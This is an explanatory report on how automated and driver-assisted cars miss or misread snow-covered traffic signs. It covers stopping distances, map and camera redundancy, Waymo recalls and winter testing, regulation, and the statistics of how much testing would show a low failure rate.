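A car that has missed or misread a sign still has to choose a speed and decide whether to stop. A stored map, the behaviour of other traffic or a human driver may correct the error before it causes harm. How well each works depends on the kind of sign.

### From a sign error to its consequences

| Error | Stored map | Other traffic | Human driver |
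|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a permanent stop sign | Usually contains the sign | A car ahead may stop, but there may be no car ahead | May recognize the octagon or know the junction |
| The camera reads a permanent 30 as 80 | Usually contains the 30 | Cars ahead drive at about 30 | Can ignore the number on the dashboard |
| The camera misses a temporary road-closure sign | Usually shows the road as open | Cars ahead turn off before the closure | May notice cones, workers or flashing lights |

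If nothing corrects the first error, the car enters the junction without slowing down. It can still brake when it detects a crossing vehicle, but snow makes that harder as well. The stopping distance is roughly

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Assume a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² on packed snow. At 50 km/h, a car then needs 28 m to stop on the dry road and 62 m on the snow. If the crossing vehicle comes into view 40 m ahead, the car stops in time only on the dry road.

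For the misread speed limit, the formula gives stopping distances on packed snow of 26 m at 30 km/h and 146 m at 80 km/h. A cautious driver or a well-designed system would not drive at 80 km/h on that surface, whatever number the camera reads. The error may therefore matter more the day after the storm, when ploughs and salt have cleared the road but snow still covers the signs. The road surface then gives no reason to slow down, and the stopping distances are 13 m at 30 km/h and 58 m at 80 km/h.

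With driver assistance, a person makes the final decision. A driver who sees "80" on the dashboard in a residential street will probably ignore it, but is more likely to believe a 70 where the limit is 50. When snow covers the sign, the driver is less able to catch a mistake because they can't read the sign either, though a driver who knows the road can still remember the limit.

### Why temporary and changed signs are a weak point

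Suppose a camera misses 20% of signs on a snowy day, and the map lacks the correct entry for 0.5% of permanent signs and 90% of temporary ones. Suppose also that 1 sign in 100 is temporary. If the camera and the map fail independently, then out of 100,000 signs they both fail on 99 permanent ones and 180 temporary ones. Temporary signs are 1% of all signs but account for about 65% of the camera's misses that the map doesn't correct.

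A changed sign creates a different problem because the map is wrong. If a road authority lowers a limit from 80 to 50 in December and snow covers the new sign, the map still gives 80 and the camera can't read the new limit. Other cars can't report the change either, because the snow hides the sign from them too.

The clearest public evidence about temporary signs comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (robotaxis) in about 15 US cities, and it concerns roadworks, not snow. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026. In each, a car did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a motorway construction zone. The road authority had planned these closures in advance, so a map could in principle have included them.

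Quartz (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, the software failed to detect closure signs or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, so recognition was only part of the problem. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

Incidents continued after Waymo's corrections. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. In one of the incidents behind the decision, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on the same road near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so they are a poorer check on one another than human drivers are.

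Software can also detect a temporary sign but misinterpret it. In Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, a city official describes a Waymo car that treated a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road.

The stop sign on a school bus is even harder to map, because it moves with the bus and applies only when the driver extends it. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed stopped buses with the sign out. It is unclear from public accounts whether the cameras missed the signs or the software responded wrongly after detecting them.

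### What Waymo claims about winter driving

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes the company's winter programme. By then its cars had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, mainly in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, lowers the car's speed when it detects poor grip, and shares road conditions with the rest of the fleet.

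Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. One simulation reproduces the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which Waymo describes as a once-in-100-years event. Simulation is a sensible choice for snow too rare to wait for, though it has the limits of any artificial snow.

The company made these claims without publishing test results, and it doesn't mention traffic signs. Cleaning the sensors removes snow from the lens, and information about grip helps the car choose a safe speed, but neither reveals a number hidden under snow on a sign. In SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that robotaxis could struggle with partly snow-covered signs and lane markings unless developers train them specifically on such cases. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but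 it agrees with the results of the experiments on pasted cover and falling snow.

The tests continued through the following winter. Hunt (2026) reports that Waymo released footage in March from six snowy locations, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. The Philadelphia car drove on a freshly ploughed street with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo said it was improving battery charging in the cold and places to pick up passengers beside snowbanks, among other things. In April, the company tested its newest system in Truckee, in the Sierra Nevada, again with a safety driver (KUNR, *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026).

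Denver had a warm, dry winter, which left little snow to practise on. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026), Waymo said this mattered little because what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. That is partly convincing for signs, since American stop signs and speed-limit signs look much the same in Minneapolis and Atlanta. A lack of examples of local signs in snow is therefore less of a problem than it would be between Sweden and Spain. But the snow itself may differ, and Waymo has not published scores for a recognizer trained in one snowy city and tested in another.

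CityNews' *Waymo sets sights on Toronto as self-driving ride service eyes 2028 launch* (2026) reports Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, over more than 400 million km. However, Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026) says the company's published safety data, which run to June 2026, include no snow. The same article quotes the University of Toronto researcher Steven Waslander, who said in February that no commercial driverless service was operating in winter conditions, but considered many of those conditions "reasonably manageable".

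### Denver, Detroit, Toronto and Fairbanks

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026 and called the city its "first true winter weather market". By November it had 60 vehicles in a 50-square-mile area there. In late November the company was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), so the opening doesn't mean that they drive without a person in all snow conditions.

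The coming winter in Detroit could allow a comparison of two robotaxi designs. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla robotaxis that rely on cameras alone and Waymo cars that also use radar and lidar. For sign recognition, the difference should matter most in detection, since lidar might help a car find a snow-covered sign. Both companies' cars need a camera to read the number on the sign, so radar and lidar can't help much if the number is completely covered.

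Evidence about Tesla's driver-assistance software in snow is thin. Gizmodo cites owners on Reddit who advise against relying on it in bad weather. Their posts may describe their experiences accurately, but don't give an error rate or separate sign errors from problems with lanes or grip.

Waymo is at an earlier stage in Toronto, where it began testing in October 2026 with specialists behind the wheel and plans to carry passengers in 2028. Its first task is to map the streets, and doing so in autumn would also provide the snow-free list of signs needed for a winter test. The public may want to see the results of such a test. In a survey described in HeadTopics' *Poll*, a repost of a CBC News report, 24% of respondents chose the Canadian winter as their greatest concern about driverless cars.

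Waymo has announced "closed-course evaluations and heavy snowfall data collection" for Alaska. The company did not name a city, but Governor Mike Dunleavy named Fairbanks, and residents soon saw test cars there. *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (Herbert, 2026) reports that local people and officials had little warning. A specialist stays at the wheel, according to RedState's opinion piece *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026), which quotes the local reporting.

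A winter in Fairbanks may be a poor test of how well a system handles covered signs in an Atlanta ice storm. Fairbanks is a demanding place to drive, with ice fog, snow berms and less than four hours of daylight at midwinter, but its dry snow sticks to signs less than wet snow or freezing rain does. The long nights also make reflective signs easier to detect.

### Operational design domains and pauses in service

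The operator of a driverless service can restrict its cars to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the automated system is designed to work. The system therefore doesn't have to handle every kind of winter weather. Waymo's stated policy is to limit or pause service, for hours or even days, when the weather goes beyond what it has validated.

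Pausing service during snow is especially suitable where snow is rare. An operator that stops for two days a year loses about 0.5% of its service and may avoid most of the covered signs its cars would have encountered. In a city with snow on 50 days a year, the operator would lose about 14% of its service, so it has a much stronger reason to make its cars work in snow.

The ice storm forecast for Atlanta in January 2026 tested this approach. AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026) describes the companies' plans on the Friday before the storm, when forecasters expected up to an inch of ice from Saturday to Monday. Waymo had made no changes by that afternoon but said it would adjust its operations. May Mobility, whose cars carried a standby operator, said it would suspend service if necessary. Neither company appears to have published how many hours it operated on ice or how many signs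 its cars missed, so the episode is evidence only of their plans.

Waymo's responses to rain are better evidence of how pauses work in practice. On 18 November 2026, robotaxis blocked traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company's app announced a pause at about 11 a.m. that day. The following Monday, Waymo paused service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. The first pause came after some cars were already in trouble, and the same could happen in snow if the forecast misses it.

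When a driverless service pauses, cars already on the road still have to return to their depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that during a power failure in San Francisco, the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. After a sudden snowfall, returning cars could pass the same covered signs that the pause was meant to avoid, unless human drivers collected the cars.

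Deciding when to resume service is also difficult because snow may still cover the signs after the sky clears and the road dries. A rule based only on the forecast and the road surface would then restart the service too early. The operator could first send out cars with human drivers and compare the signs the cars detect with the map. If the map lists 40 signs on a route and a car detects 31, the operator knows which nine to check. This comparison doesn't reveal covered temporary signs that are missing from the map, so the operator also needs a current list of roadworks from the city.

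### Rules for cars and for drivers

Private cars with driver assistance stay on the road when a driverless service pauses. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system determines the speed limit from signs detected by a camera, map data, or both, and warns the driver when the car exceeds it. The driver can exceed the displayed limit or switch the system off, but the system must switch back on the next time the car starts.

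The regulation calls for performance targets that keep errors low in real driving. Using both sources helps with permanent signs in snow. If crusted snow covers a temporary 30 sign, the system will probably display the ordinary limit, and the driver may have no other information about the temporary one.

Developers also work with ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera that can't see through snow is working as designed, so a standard limited to faulty parts would not cover the resulting error.

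ISO 21448 divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A covered stop sign is a known hazard, but a strip of snow that makes an 80 look like a 30 in every frame may remain unknown until someone looks for it. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups by improving the system or restricting where it operates, then use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for snow-covered signs, so developers have to choose and defend one.

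American rules for driverless cars put more weight on permits and enforcement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the regulations the state approved on 28 April 2026. Authorities can now cite a driverless car for a moving violation, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. In that report, Koopman argues that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a public count of violations might influence it. A Denver official said that in Colorado, Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box, and that no public official assessed the claim. The Denver launch is therefore not independent evidence that the cars can read signs in snow.

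For human drivers, German law offers a fairly practical answer. The motoring site Autohub relays guidance from the insurer ARAG, which cites a ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm (case III-3 RBs 336/09). Under that ruling, authorities must place signs so that road users can easily recognize them. ARAG adds several rules for snow:

- A driver from elsewhere doesn't have to get out and check what limit a snow-covered sign shows.
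- A driver who knows the area should keep to the usual limit.
- The general limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas applies whether or not drivers can read the signs.
- Drivers must obey a covered sign that they can recognize by its shape, such as the octagonal stop sign or the inverted triangle for "give way".

No court appears to have applied these rules to a driverless car, but they suggest reasonable requirements for one. A car with a detailed map resembles a driver who knows the area, so "the sign was covered" would be a weak excuse for exceeding a permanent speed limit. A recognizer should also learn that a snow-covered octagon beside a junction means "stop" even if none of the letters are visible. Leaving unreadable signs out of training sets makes this harder to learn.

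A temporary speed limit sign covered by snow is difficult for both human drivers and software. A visitor could not have known the limit, and even a local driver may have had no chance to learn it. The law may excuse both drivers, but the workers beyond the sign are in just as much danger.

### Why the lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety

No public recall or incident report appears to describe an automated car missing or misreading a sign because of snow. This is weak evidence of safety, because driverless cars have driven very little in snow and so have probably passed few covered signs. During the winter tests, a person sat behind the wheel and could correct an error before it had any consequence.

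Sign errors are also hard for outsiders to notice. A car that drives into floodwater is easier to notice because it stays there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists such an event from April 2026, when an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. A car that passes a covered 30 mph sign at 40 mph keeps driving. If it crashes later, the crash report may mention snow on the road but not the sign several hundred metres back.

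Denver's police record has similar limits. By November, officers had responded to four minor crashes involving Waymo cars, none of them Waymo's fault, but the public service had been open for only about two and a half months, mostly before winter.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the covered signs it meets. If the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, n has to be large enough that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass only 5% of the time:

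(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

If a vehicle meets 200 covered signs a year, the test takes 150 vehicle-years. The figure of 200 is an assumption, and it is probably far too high for a warm region. At five covered signs a year, the test would take 6,000 vehicle-years. One failure does not make the test useless, but it does make it longer:

| Failures observed | Encounters needed | Vehicle-years at 200 covered signs a year |
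|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 237 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 315 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 526 |

A good system can easily fail the shortest version of the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Developers should therefore plan for more than 150 vehicle-years even if they expect to pass.

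The target of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict either. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles. If each encountered 200 covered signs a year, the fleet would encounter 800,000, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 80 failures a year. Many would cause no harm, but missing a stop sign could kill someone.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If Denver's 60 cars each passed the same 500 covered signs, they could reach 30,000 encounters in a day or two. But the snow would cover the same part of each sign every time, and the cars run the same software. If they all respond to a given sign the same way, the test contains only 500 independent encounters. With no failures, it would show that p is below about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The evidence would be weaker still because the same storm covered all 500 signs.

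Testing the camera and map separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the camera fails on 20% of covered signs and the map is wrong for 0.05% of permanent signs. If these errors are independent, both sources fail on 1 covered sign in 10,000. Engineers can measure the camera's failure rate to within about 4 percentage points using 400 independent signs. They can check the map in summer, when every sign is readable, and 6,000 checks without an error would show that the map's error rate is below 0.05%.

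This shortcut works only if the map stays correct between summer and winter, so it doesn't work for changed or temporary signs. No camera can read the number on a temporary sign whose face is completely covered with a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. A realistic test would instead check whether the car detects the plate, cones or workers and slows down.

A closed course makes that test much quicker because the crew can cover the signs with snow. At 100 different signs a day, they would need 300 days for 30,000 encounters, and they could reuse the recordings to check sign recognition after each software update. The results would apply only to snow like that used in the test. Waymo's planned closed-course tests in Alaska could include such an experiment, but the company has not said whether they will involve traffic signs.
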